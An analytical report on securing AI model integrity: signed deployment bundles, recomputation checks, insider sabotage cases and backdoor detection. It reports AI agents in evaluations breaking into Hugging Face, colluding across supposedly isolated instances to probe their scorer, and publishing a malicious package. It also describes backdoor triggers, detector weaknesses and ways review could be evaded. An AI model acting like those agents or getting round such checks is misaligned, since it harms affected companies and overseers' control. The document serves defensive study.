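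A government may also care more than the company does about a delay to a national AI programme. ARI (2026), a US policy group, wants the president to designate AI as critical infrastructure and Congress to authorise security baselines for it. Baselines could usefully require error correction, distant backups and shared stocks of transformers. They would not protect data centres from missiles, and a cloud company cannot buy air defence.

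Nobody can currently rule out hidden changes to a delivered accelerator without destroying the device. Confidential computing cannot guarantee integrity against a well-equipped attacker with physical access to the server. Existing methods also cannot reliably distinguish careful sabotage from rare hardware faults within a single run. If an attack destroys the power supply of a large training site, the developer cannot quickly replace the site.

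## Confirming that the deployed model is the approved one

Users may get answers from a system that nobody approved even if the developer signs clean weights and copies them correctly to every server. The weights are only one of several things that determine an answer, and a hash of the weights file doesn't cover the others.

### What else determines an answer

When a message arrives, a router may choose which of several models receives it. Software then wraps the message in a chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins, and puts the system prompt in front. The model scores every possible next token, sampling code picks one with some controlled randomness, and these two steps repeat for each new token.

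| Part | What could change while the original weights file still matches its hash |
|---|---|
| Quantisation | Rounding shifts some of the model's decisions |
| Adapter (a small set of extra weights) | The model gains behaviour that the base model lacks |
| Chat template | The template adds an instruction that users can't see |
| System prompt | New standing instructions affect every answer |
| Router | Some requests go to a weaker or unapproved model |
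| Context handling | The software drops the earlier part of a long conversation |
| Sampling code | The service picks tokens that the model considers unlikely |

A change to one part can also exploit a weakness in another. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a malicious system prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor, which would keep the backdoor active in every conversation.

Ordinary faults show how much these parts matter. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes a bug that stopped Anthropic's service from choosing the most likely tokens. It went undetected for weeks, although it put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The paper also cites tests of companies that serve Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Some companies' tool use was only 61–72% similar to that of a reference version.

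### Approving a release

Banerjee and Aarne recommend multi-party authorisation before a model goes into service, an independent check that it matches the approved checkpoint, and a log of who approved it, what testing took place and how the model should behave. Since the checkpoint is only one of the parts, people should approve the complete bundle. One workable procedure is:

1. Engineers assemble the bundle and list the hash of every part in a manifest. The parts include the converted weights, adapters, tokenizer, template, system prompt, filters, routing rules, sampling settings and server software.
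2. Evaluators test that exact bundle and attach the manifest's hash to their results.
3. At least two people from different teams read the results and sign the manifest, each with a key on their own hardware device.
4. Somebody outside the release team hashes the files on the servers and compares them with the manifest.
5. The release system records the approvers, the tests and the intended behaviour in a log that another administrator controls.

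The servers should reject any bundle without a valid signed manifest. Without this check, the signatures only record what people agreed to, and the servers run whatever is in the folder. The approvers sign with separate hardware keys because a single intruder controlled both approving accounts in the October LiteLLM attack.

Requiring approval will probably be hardest for system prompts, because a company may want to change one within minutes. In an emergency, one engineer could be allowed to restore the previous bundle, which has already passed its tests, while anything new would still need two approvals. The developer also has to revoke the manifest of any version with known faults, or an attacker could reinstall that version while its signatures are still valid.

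#### Models used only inside the company

Banerjee suspects that controls are weaker for models that a company uses only internally. This seems likely, since researchers start and stop many experimental models, and internal models have no launch date by which someone must sign off on them and no public users who might notice odd answers.

The damage could still be serious, because these models write the company's own software. Banerjee and Aarne cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, who reported that AI wrote all the code he contributed in December 2025. Someone who altered the system prompt of an internal coding model might be able to plant flaws in the software that trains the next model.

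It would be better to base the two-signature rule on what a model can change, because requiring two signatures for every experiment would be unworkable. A researcher could run any checkpoint in an isolated environment without approval, but a model that can write to training code, datasets or stored weights would need a signed bundle, even if the public never uses the model.

### The change to Grok's system prompt

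In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa to answers on unrelated subjects. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, bypassing the company's review process for prompts. It said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not say who made the change or how they did it.

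Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that in February an xAI co-founder had already blamed a rogue employee for another unapproved prompt change, which briefly made Grok censor sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

Checking the weights would not have helped in the May incident, since by xAI's account only the prompt had changed. xAI required prompt changes to be reviewed, but a prompt could evidently reach users without review. A server that refuses any prompt without two valid signatures is the control most likely to have stopped the change. It would fail if the person changing the prompt could also switch off the signature check or edit the list of trusted keys, so no single employee should be able to do either. Comparing the running prompt with the approved one every minute would not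 have prevented the change, but it could have let xAI reverse it before most users saw it.

xAI promised additional checks so that employees can't modify the prompt without review, which deals with the cause if the servers enforce them. It also set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers. That works for answers as conspicuous as these, but an instruction to slightly favour one company's products might have drawn no complaints.

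The third measure was to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub. Outsiders can review the published text, but they can't tell whether the servers use it. This became a problem in July, after Grok posted antisemitic remarks. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison noticed that a line xAI blamed for the incident was missing from the history of its published prompts. He suggested updating the public copy automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt.

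Signatures might not have prevented the July incident. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports xAI's explanation that an update to upstream code unexpectedly brought in deprecated instructions and was live for 16 hours. The update sounds routine, and reviewers might well have signed it. Hashing the prompt file could also have missed the old instructions if they were stored elsewhere in the code. It is safer to compare the complete text that reaches the model with the approved version, after removing parts that legitimately vary, such as the date.

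### Checking a running service

An intruder may alter a server after the model is released, so the developer has to keep checking that the server is running the approved model. It can re-hash the files, use hardware attestation, or recompute some of the model's answers.

#### Re-hashing

Banerjee and Aarne recommend periodically checking served models against reference hashes. Hashing a terabyte of weights takes under three minutes at the 6.4 gigabytes a second mentioned earlier for an ordinary computer. The checks should come at random times. If a server is checked once an hour, an intruder who swaps the weights for ten minutes has about a one-in-six chance of being caught.

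As with checkpoints during training, an intruder who controls the machine can make it report the expected hash. The checker can make this harder by sending a fresh random number for the server to hash together with the weights, so reusing an old hash won't work. But the intruder could still keep a clean copy of the weights on disk to hash while the accelerators run different weights.

#### Attestation

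Banerjee and Aarne would ideally like the check to run through a hardware-enforced channel, which attestation comes close to providing. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that attestation moves trust to the chip vendor's keys and firmware. It also ties the service to particular Nvidia-style confidential accelerators and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

A system prompt may change many times after launch, so a statement made at launch won't cover later versions. The developer can instead attest server software that refuses unsigned prompts. The statement then shows that this rule was in force when the server started, but not which prompt the server is using.

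#### Recomputing sampled answers

The developer can also check the deployed model's answers by having a trusted machine with the approved bundle repeat the calculation for a random sample of requests and compare the results. The check can't require an exact match, because rounding depends on server load as well as chip type. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran the same input through a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 times with no deliberate randomness and got 80 different outputs.

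Their method, Token-DiFR, measures how large each disagreement is. Many services choose a token by adding random noise to each score and taking the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, so a trusted machine that knows the seed can reproduce it exactly. Any remaining disagreement must come from the scores. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Token | Noise | Trusted machine: score | Trusted machine: total | Server: score | Server: total |
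|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.20 | 3.10 | 3.30 | 3.09 | 3.29 |
| dog | 0.28 | 3.00 | 3.28 | 3.02 | 3.30 |
| bird | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.11 |

The server returns "dog", while the trusted machine would have chosen "cat". On the trusted machine's figures the gap is 3.30 − 3.28 = 0.02, which rounding could explain. If the server had returned "bird", the gap would have been 2.20. In general, if *t* is the token the server returned and *v* is the one the trusted machine prefers, the gap is

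*δ* = (*ℓ*ᵥ + *T* × *g*ᵥ) − (*ℓ*ₜ + *T* × *g*ₜ)

where *ℓ* is a token's score, *g* is its noise and *T* is the temperature, which sets how much the noise counts.

To set the tolerance, Karvonen and colleagues ran the approved configuration on different accelerators and recorded the average gap over batches of tokens. They then looked for services whose average was higher than normal variation between runs of the approved model would explain, with a false-positive rate of at most 1%. Averaging helps because, as *IMMACULATE* (2026) explains, different weights shift the scores systematically, while runs of the approved model differ only by numerical noise.

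In tests on models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Token-DiFR separated 4-bit weights from the approved 16-bit ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A subtler change, storing the model's working memory of the conversation in 8 bits, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For the largest model, when the honest runs came from several kinds of hardware, the standard score could not distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0. It also missed a bug that chose at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. Both were detectable when the trusted machine used the same hardware and software as the server, so a developer checking its own service should use the same setup on both.

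Rechecking 1% of answers would add roughly 0.2–0.3% to the computing bill, or somewhat more if users send long prompts. The trusted machine already has the whole answer, so it can process all the tokens in parallel, which is often three to five times faster than generating them. Investigating false alarms may cost more. A developer who checks 1,000 batches a day at a 1% false-positive rate will get about ten false alarms a day.

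A variant, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed copies of the model's internal values and can detect 4-bit weights from two tokens. In the easier tests it needed less than one extra byte per token. It does not check the sampling step, so it would have missed a fault like Anthropic's. Karvonen and colleagues suggest combining the two methods for critical uses.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) uses the same approach to detect a server that smuggles out weights by hiding them in its answers. One system could therefore help against both theft and tampering.

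#### What recomputation would catch

Karvonen and colleagues tested cost-cutting and bugs, not deliberate backdoors. Recomputation would probably have exposed the May change to Grok, because the approved prompt would almost never lead to remarks about South Africa in an answer about software. But the trusted machine would have to add the approved prompt itself. If it copied the prompt from the server's log, it would reproduce the tampered answer and detect no mismatch.

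A narrow backdoor is harder to catch because ordinary answers may stay within the tolerance. A triggered answer would probably fall well outside it, but a developer who rechecks 1% of answers has only a 1% chance of sampling any particular one. The seeds should also come from a separate machine, since an attacker who chooses them could try many until the approved model gives the desired answer.

Re-hashing covers every server but works only if the server's software hasn't been compromised. Recomputation works even on a compromised server, though it covers only a sample. A developer should probably use both, with different administrators for the servers and the trusted machine, and add attestation where its hardware supports it.

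### What a user could check

Users of a closed model can't recompute its answers, because they don't have the weights, the hidden prompt or the seed. If several companies serve the same model, users can at least compare the services. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a test that identifies a model by how often it gives different one-token answers, using at most a few hundred output tokens. The test needs a reference service that the user trusts, such as the developer's own. It can therefore expose a reseller who substitutes a cheaper model, but not tampering at the developer, which would affect the reference too. A dishonest reseller could also recognise published test prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

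A developer could attach a signed receipt to each answer, giving the model version and hashes of the system prompt and the governing specification, which sets out how the model should behave. Song objects that a receipt is only a statement by the party under suspicion. Even so, if the developer also publishes its manifests, users can check that they have all been told about the same version, and an auditor can read a secret prompt and confirm that its hash matches the one on the receipts.

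#### Cryptographic proofs of an answer

Cryptographic proofs, which are far too expensive for a training run, could also cover single answers, and the cost of producing one is falling quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one inference by a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. *Sable* (2026) reports 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per parameter and token on a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 30.2 for zkLLM on a 13-billion one, although part of the gain comes from faster hardware. For 1,000 tokens, that works out to

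32 billion × 1,000 × 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds ≈ 15 to 24 seconds

However, *Sable* does not yet hide the weights, so it doesn't suit a closed model. FlashProve does hide them, but according to Song, proving takes about 71 to 93 times as long as processing the same input in an ordinary deployment.

Many of these systems prove a version of the calculation that uses simplified arithmetic rather than the one the server performed. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) acknowledges that such a proof is not evidence that the original run took place.

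Song, an independent researcher, proposes to prove randomly chosen parts of the server's real calculation instead. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds to produce and about 10 milliseconds to check. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the tokens would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the computation about 6.6-fold. The method suits Song's purpose of catching companies that save money by serving a cheaper model. It offers little protection against sabotage, where changing one line of code may be enough, and Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output from its scope.

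#### Proving that a model follows a specification

A developer can easily show users which specification it claims to follow, but proving that it trained the model to follow that specification is much harder.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that comes closest. Clients recompute blocks of a provider's fine-tuning and inference inside protected hardware and compare the results with the recorded hashes and values, within a tolerance for rounding. This can show that the provider carried out the recorded steps, at least for the blocks that clients check, but not that those steps teach what the specification requires.

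Suppose a specification calls for political even-handedness, and the developer fine-tunes the model on 100,000 answers that a grading model approved. A perfect proof of training would show that these answers produced these weights. Somebody would still have to judge whether the grader was even-handed, and a dataset like those in Phantom Transfer could pass that review and still carry a bias. Even with good data, the model might not behave as intended on new questions. "Trained to this specification" has no exact mathematical definition, so a cryptographic proof cannot yet establish it.

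For a frontier model with secret weights, nobody can yet prove to users, with a practical amount of computation, that an answer is free of small changes. Developers can recompute answers with little computation, but checking a 1% sample will usually miss a backdoor used only once. The DiFR tests also do not show how well this method works on models above 30 billion parameters. No current method can prove that a model's training made it follow a given specification.

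## Limiting what insiders and AI agents can change

Most of the checks described so far depend on people whom the developer trusts to hold the signing keys, edit the training code and decide whether a failed check matters. Passwords and firewalls keep strangers out, but they don't help if one of these people turns against the company. An insider's commands come from a valid account on an approved machine and look much like the thousands of others that engineers run every day. A developer therefore has to limit what any one person can change and keep records that this person can't alter.

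### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project. According to Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*, the company said its commercial projects, online services and large language models were unaffected. Social media posts had claimed that the intern disrupted more than 8,000 accelerators and caused tens of millions of dollars in losses, claims that ByteDance called overblown.

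ByteDance then sued the intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) says that the company accused him of tampering with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources, and that he repeatedly denied involvement. Insurance Journal (2024), relying on the state-owned Legal Weekly, describes the target as infrastructure for training large language models, which fits poorly with ByteDance's statement.

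The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) that the first court awarded 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected the larger claim and the request for an apology. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026.

Tian now admits part of it, saying he interfered with another intern's jobs about five times in ten days because that intern had been stopping other people's work. In a Bloomberg interview reported in IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, he said he had wanted to free computing power for other researchers and had been wrong to do it. Former colleagues, three of them named, allege that the interference lasted about four months and affected two projects. They say the first project used fewer than 100 accelerators, at a time when nobody was competing for large amounts of computing power.

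虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026) gives the colleagues' account in more detail, but warns that it is one-sided and that Tian had not responded to it. They say that one machine in a hundred would fail during a run, then work normally when engineers tested it alone. The team suspected the network or the hardware and worked in shifts around the clock. Tian allegedly attended the daily meetings where they discussed what to check next. On 30 July an engineer happened to find altered code on one machine, and login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used that machine.

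Nobody now disputes that some interference took place, but accounts differ on whether it lasted ten days, two months or more than four months. If the colleagues are right, a junior employee with no special authority went undetected from mid-March to the end of July. A suspect was identified from the login records within a day, but only once somebody knew which machine to check.

### How many people can make a change

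Least privilege means giving each account only the access its current work requires. It often fails because people change jobs and keep their old access.

In 2024, an engineer at a Beijing company deleted 89 terabytes belonging to another department, including training data and models it had developed, according to 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026). The company had told his department three times to move its files to a new cluster, after which the staff would lose access to the old one. His old login still worked a month later, when he started the deletion. Maintenance staff stopped it after 17 hours. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and his appeal failed.

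The engineer said he thought the files were useless. Prosecutors concluded that he wanted space to run an acquaintance's model on the company's machines. Either way, he apparently wasn't trying to sabotage anything, but a saboteur with the same login could have altered the data instead of deleting it. An alarm would have helped too. If the deletion ran at a steady rate, stopping it after ten minutes would have kept the loss under one terabyte.

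Access that expires unless somebody renews it would have prevented this case. This policy is harder to apply to researchers, who often can't predict what access they will need. Managers under pressure may also renew everything without checking whether it is still needed.

Multi-party authorisation goes further, but its value depends on how many people hold the power. Suppose *n* people can make or approve a change, and each has an independent chance *p* of being malicious or having a stolen account. The chance that there are at least two such people is

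*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

With an invented *p* of 1%, the results are:

| People with access | Chance of at least one bad account | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39.5% | 8.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% |

Reducing the group from 50 to 10 helps about as much as adding a second approver, and doing both helps far more. But the calculation assumes that compromising one person or account doesn't make it easier to compromise another. A foreign intelligence service that has recruited one engineer can ask who else might be willing, and at LiteLLM, one intruder controlled both approving accounts.

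Honest approvers also miss things. If each reviewer overlooks a disguised flaw 30% of the time, two independent reviewers will both miss it 9% of the time. If the second reviewer simply trusts the first in half of all cases, the figure rises to

0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 19.5%

A developer can measure this by occasionally submitting harmless planted flaws and counting how many get approved. As with the signature check on system prompts, nobody should be able to switch off the two-person rule on their own.

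### Logs, vetting and separate auditors

Logs of administrators' actions, like the training log, belong on a system that someone else runs. They can still fail there because they record what an account did but not why. When a manager asked Tian about the login, he allegedly said he had only wanted to study the code, which is a believable answer from an intern. An alert whenever someone changes files on a machine assigned to another project would be more useful, but a team that gets hundreds of alerts a day will probably start to ignore them.

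Vetting includes background checks before hiring and watching for warning signs afterwards. Like data filters, it produces mostly false alarms when the threat is rare. In a company of 2,000 people with two saboteurs, a screening process that catches half of all saboteurs and has a false-positive rate of 2% would flag about one saboteur and 40 innocent people. Vetting before hiring also can't detect a grievance that develops later. Tian had been at ByteDance for three years. Vetting is still worth doing for the few people who hold signing keys, because investigators can look at each of them closely.

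The people who train a model should not be the ones who audit it, because they could show reviewers a different model. Tian's former colleagues allege that when he demonstrated his image model to the team, he was really running PixArt, an open-source model, and that his own model was in much worse condition. This is unproven, but if true, it was a swap attack on the reviewers. Auditors can prevent such attacks by loading the weights themselves from signed storage and running them on their own machines.

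Separation fails when auditors need the training team to explain what they are looking at, or when both groups report to the same manager. Separation is also difficult during an investigation. If the colleagues' account is true, the saboteur learned from their openness where they would look next. But a company that restricts every debugging meeting will take longer to fix ordinary faults, which are far more common than sabotage. A reasonable compromise is to let a small security team examine a sample of unexplained failures without telling the engineers which ones.

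### Senior insiders

A chief executive may be able to change the controls that an intern would have to avoid. Banerjee and Aarne worry particularly about a sudden jump in capability, when a secret loyalty would become much more valuable and the company's rules might be out of date. They imagine a chief executive or chief technology officer using a secretly loyal model to influence public policy, or sending out agents to pursue personal interests. They also note that media companies already enforce editorial lines, and that it is unclear where such standards end and enforced loyalty begins.

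The historical examples are Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron. Volkswagen is the closest parallel, because its software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Outside researchers exposed this by measuring cars' emissions on the road. The example supports independent testing more than it supports any internal control.

A senior insider may be able to compromise a model without logging in. An executive could request a special fine-tuning run for an important customer, or move a sceptical reviewer to another project. Both are ordinary management decisions and would not look suspicious in a log. According to Banerjee and Aarne, junior researchers pose a different risk because they handle the data and weights directly but attract little attention.

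Executives rarely need write access to training systems, so they should have none. An emergency override should require two people, at least one of whom doesn't report to the executive asking for it, and should expire within hours. The head of security should also be able to contact the board directly, and dismissing them should require the board's consent, though none of these measures work if the executive controls the board.

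#### Putting a key outside the company

The developer could give outsiders part of the power to approve a model. One way is secret sharing, which splits a signing key so that several holders have to cooperate. In this toy version, the key is 42, and any two of three holders can recover it. The software picks a random number, here 17, and calculates

*f*(*x*) = 42 + 17*x* (remainder after dividing by 97)

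The three holders receive *f*(1) = 59, *f*(2) = 76 and *f*(3) = 93. Together, the first and third holders can compute the random number, (93 − 59) / 2 = 17, and then the key, 59 − 17 = 42. A single holder learns nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is some random number that would have produced the same share. Real systems use far larger numbers, and some let the holders sign together without reassembling the key.

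If the company held one share and two independent bodies held the others, no executive could approve a model alone. But the two outside bodies could approve one without the company, so it would be sensible to also require the company's own signature.

Outside custody has two serious weaknesses. First, the outsiders would probably see only a list of hashes and some test results prepared by the company. If they approved everything within minutes, they would add little beyond their good reputation. Second, the company runs the servers, and an executive who can order engineers to install software that ignores signatures doesn't need anyone's key. The outside bodies would therefore need hardware attestation from the servers, or their own inspectors with access to the servers.

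### When security protects the wrong person

Strict security can also help a leader who wants to misuse a model. If only five people may see how a model is trained, and the chief executive chose all five, the rules that keep out spies also keep out employees who might object. Vetting may select for personal loyalty, and a leader could use leak investigations to find whistleblowers. Banerjee and Aarne partly concede this, saying that dividing up knowledge concentrates power.

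The objection is sound, but it applies much more to secrecy than to integrity. Two-person approval makes it harder for anyone to act alone, including the chief executive. A developer can also let many people read the records while only a few can make changes. Suppose each reader has a 2% chance of noticing an improper change and reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98ᵐ

for *m* readers. That is about 10% with five readers and 87% with a hundred. The reasons for having few people with write access are therefore also reasons for having many readers.

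System prompts, training specifications and approval logs seem safe to share widely inside the company. Sharing weights and data filters that widely is not safe, because employees could steal the weights or show an attacker how to get past the filters. For these, the best substitute for wide access is probably an auditor whom the chief executive did not choose and cannot dismiss. An auditor chosen by a government would pose a similar problem, since the government might also want a model loyal to it.

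### AI agents with access

AI agents now do much of the work for which insiders are given access. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Its September post on measuring the pace of AI development says that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and the second relies on ratings made by its own models. Neither figure measures the agents' power to approve changes, since an agent could write all of a company's code without being able to merge any of it.

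An agent that works under an employee's account gets all of the employee's permissions, including ones the employee has forgotten. The log then can't show whether the employee or the agent made a change. Each agent should have its own identity, with access that ends when the task does. The following division is a suggestion, not a description of any company's practice.

| Agent's task | Access it needs | Access to withhold |
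|---|---|---|
| Writing training code | Propose changes | Merge them, or edit the tests that check them |
| Cleaning data | Read the originals and write a new version | Overwrite frozen data or change the filters |
| Running experiments | Start jobs on an isolated cluster | Write to the main run's checkpoints |
| Reviewing other agents' work | Read the changes and comment | Edit the log or count as the only approver |

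#### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. SC Media reports that they ran code on 41 of its production dataset workers and gained access to private repositories, credentials and connected systems. The wider campaign also involved the internal store that supplies software packages to OpenAI's systems. The campaign caused an outage of research infrastructure, and staff had to replace credentials.

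OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the main model involved was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. This supports Banerjee's suspicion that controls are weaker for internal models. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

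METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

Agents with this access might have been able to alter datasets as the machines processed them. If any of the credentials gave write access, the agents could also have replaced files that other developers download for training. A compromised internal package store could be worse, because every system that installs from it might receive altered software. SC Media reports no changes to data, model files or packages, but it doesn't say that anyone ruled them out.

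#### The package published by Claude

SC Media also describes a test in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security scanner, and the agent used credentials from it to enter a security company's infrastructure before PyPI removed the package.

The package's code could presumably have changed anything the affected accounts could write to. The summary mentions stolen credentials but no altered data or models. A developer whose build system had been among the 15 would have faced the same danger as with the LiteLLM releases, even though nobody intended to attack real companies.

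Neither agent tried to tamper with its successor's training, so these incidents provide little evidence about whether models try to preserve their goals. But they show that agents can break into real systems, so Banerjee and Aarne's earlier doubts about agents' capability look out of date. The interest in the scorer is also a reason to deny agents access to the code that grades them. SC Media recommends narrow credentials, stronger network isolation and limits on who can publish software, because instructions in a prompt can't reliably contain an agent.

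### Does automation make strict controls cheaper?

Strict controls slow people down, and Banerjee and Aarne think this is a large part of why companies don't adopt them. Banerjee has argued that automation makes such controls less burdensome, which seems partly right. An agent can request access for every task without the frustration this causes people, and software can log everything the agent does. If agents write most of the code, many engineers no longer need write access, which reduces *n* in the formula above.

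The burden shifts to whoever approves the work. Suppose agents propose 2,000 changes a day, and two people each spend ten minutes on every change. Reviewing them would take about 667 hours a day, or more than 80 full-time reviewers. If only 5% of the changes affect training code, data, filters or evaluations, reviewing those would take about 33 hours, or four people. Even if each reviewer spent an hour on each of these changes, the developer would need only 25 people, which a frontier developer can afford. Banerjee's claim is therefore plausible if the developer can reliably identify the sensitive changes. An agent that can decide which changes count as sensitive could avoid review by labeling its own changes as not sensitive.

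Agents that are copies of one model are not independent reviewers. If the model is compromised, the authoring agent and both approving agents may all favour the same hidden change. The Hugging Face incident illustrates the risk, since more than half of the agents joined in. Two approvals from the same model should therefore count as one. Using a model from another company as a reviewer would help, but it may have been trained on some of the same poisoned public data, and the developer would have to give it access to confidential code.

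Automation probably makes strict controls less burdensome for work that cannot affect the next model. The effort saved doesn't justify removing human approval for changes to a successor's data, training code or graders, because a compromised model could then affect every later one. However, human reviewers may not understand the changes they approve, especially as agents take on more of the research.

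Current methods cannot reliably distinguish a careful insider's sabotage from ordinary work or an honest mistake. No internal control can constrain an executive who controls both the board and the people running the servers, and outside custody doesn't solve this unless outsiders can check those servers. Nobody has shown that AI reviewers can catch well-disguised sabotage by a model as capable as they are, or that people can review AI agents' research closely enough to do without AI reviewers.

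## Examining a finished model and recovering from a compromise

Controls on staff and AI agents will sometimes fail, and a model can pick up a backdoor from data that everyone handled correctly. Developers therefore have to examine the finished model and plan how to respond if they find a compromise.

In a black-box audit, testers give the model inputs and study its answers. In a white-box audit, they also read the weights and the activations, the internal values that the model computes as it processes an input. Black-box tests reveal only behaviour that the test inputs trigger. If one ordinary prompt in a million activates a backdoor, a test with 100,000 such prompts has about a 10% chance of activating it. The weights contain the backdoor even if no test activates it, but testers have to know what to look for among billions of numbers.

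One of the simplest white-box tools is a linear probe, which turns the activations *h* at one point in the model into a single score:

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

Testers fit *w* and *b* to examples of normal and bad behaviour so that the bad examples score higher. They don't have examples of the real hidden behaviour, because they haven't found it yet, so they have to plant a similar behaviour in another model and hope that the two behaviours produce similar activations.

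### What the TrojAI detectors found

The largest public test of such methods is probably TrojAI, which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports the results. For each round, evaluators at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and other laboratories prepared clean models and models with backdoors. Research teams submitted detectors, and the evaluators ran them on models the teams had never seen.

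The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, but works best on small models for which the detector has reference examples. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off a backdoor. For an image classifier, the detector might look for the smallest patch that makes the model label every picture "stop sign", then repeat the search for each of the other labels. A backdoor acts as a shortcut to one label, so that label will need a suspiciously small patch. Trigger inversion takes much more computation than weight analysis but was generally more successful.

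The table reports AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The first six rows show the best results listed for teams that used trigger inversion, and the last row covers all submitted detectors.

| Models in the round | AUC |
|---|---|
| Image classifiers, 2020–2022 | 0.86–0.93 |
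| Text classification and question answering, 2021 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Object detectors, 2022–2023 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Agents in a simple game, 2023 | 1.00 |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 |
| Language models, October 2024 | Below 0.6 |

The perfect score on language models is weaker evidence than it looks, because that round had only 12 models. Suppose six of them were clean and a detector wrongly flagged none. Its true false-positive rate could still be as high as

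1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 39%

at the usual 95% confidence level.

The winning detector, BAIT, also relied on backdoors producing a fixed reply, but many don't. When an attacker trains a model to give one fixed reply to a trigger, the words of that reply become so closely linked that the first word alone makes the model likely to produce the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a first word and looks for a continuation to which the model assigns abnormally high probability. It averaged an AUC of 0.98 on a wider set of 125 language models, but the backdoors in those tests produced fixed sentences. A coding model backdoored to write a different security flaw each time has no fixed sentence for BAIT to find.

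Weaker backdoors were harder to detect. Four detectors that had achieved perfect scores gave widely varying results on 12 language models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time, and the worst result was roughly at the level of guessing. On older question-answering models, weakening the triggers lowered the typical AUC by less than 0.05. An attacker who can try a trigger many times may accept one that works only occasionally, and such a trigger could be safer to plant.

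Detectors also raised false alarms. Clean models learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector can flag these as backdoors, so finding a trigger doesn't prove that somebody planted it.

Frontier developers probably could not use the methods that learn from reference models. One image round supplied 288 models as training examples, and nobody can afford to train hundreds of frontier models, half of them with backdoors, to calibrate a detector. Reese and colleagues list models above seven billion parameters, reasoning models and AI agents among the areas that the programme did not properly cover. They found that linear probes could detect backdoor behaviour in language models, often best in the early to middle layers, but the results depended on how the trainers had inserted the backdoor.

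### Triggers that are not in the text

A tester who searches for suspicious words will miss a trigger that contains none. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained language models to misbehave when the input reached a certain length. This is possible because a language model receives each token's position as well as its identity. In a classification task, as few as 90 poisoned examples were enough to create a reliable backdoor. In other tests, a long enough input made the model reveal its system prompt, and an ordinary conversation activated the backdoor just by growing long enough.

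A backdoor triggered by prompt length alone is fairly easy to test for. If a model accepts up to 100,000 tokens, a developer can try a harmless prompt at every length with 100,000 tests, or far fewer if the backdoor activates at every length above some threshold. But Wen and colleagues also built backdoors that require both a length and a phrase. Even if the phrase is a single word, 50,000 candidate words and 100,000 exact lengths make 5 billion combinations.

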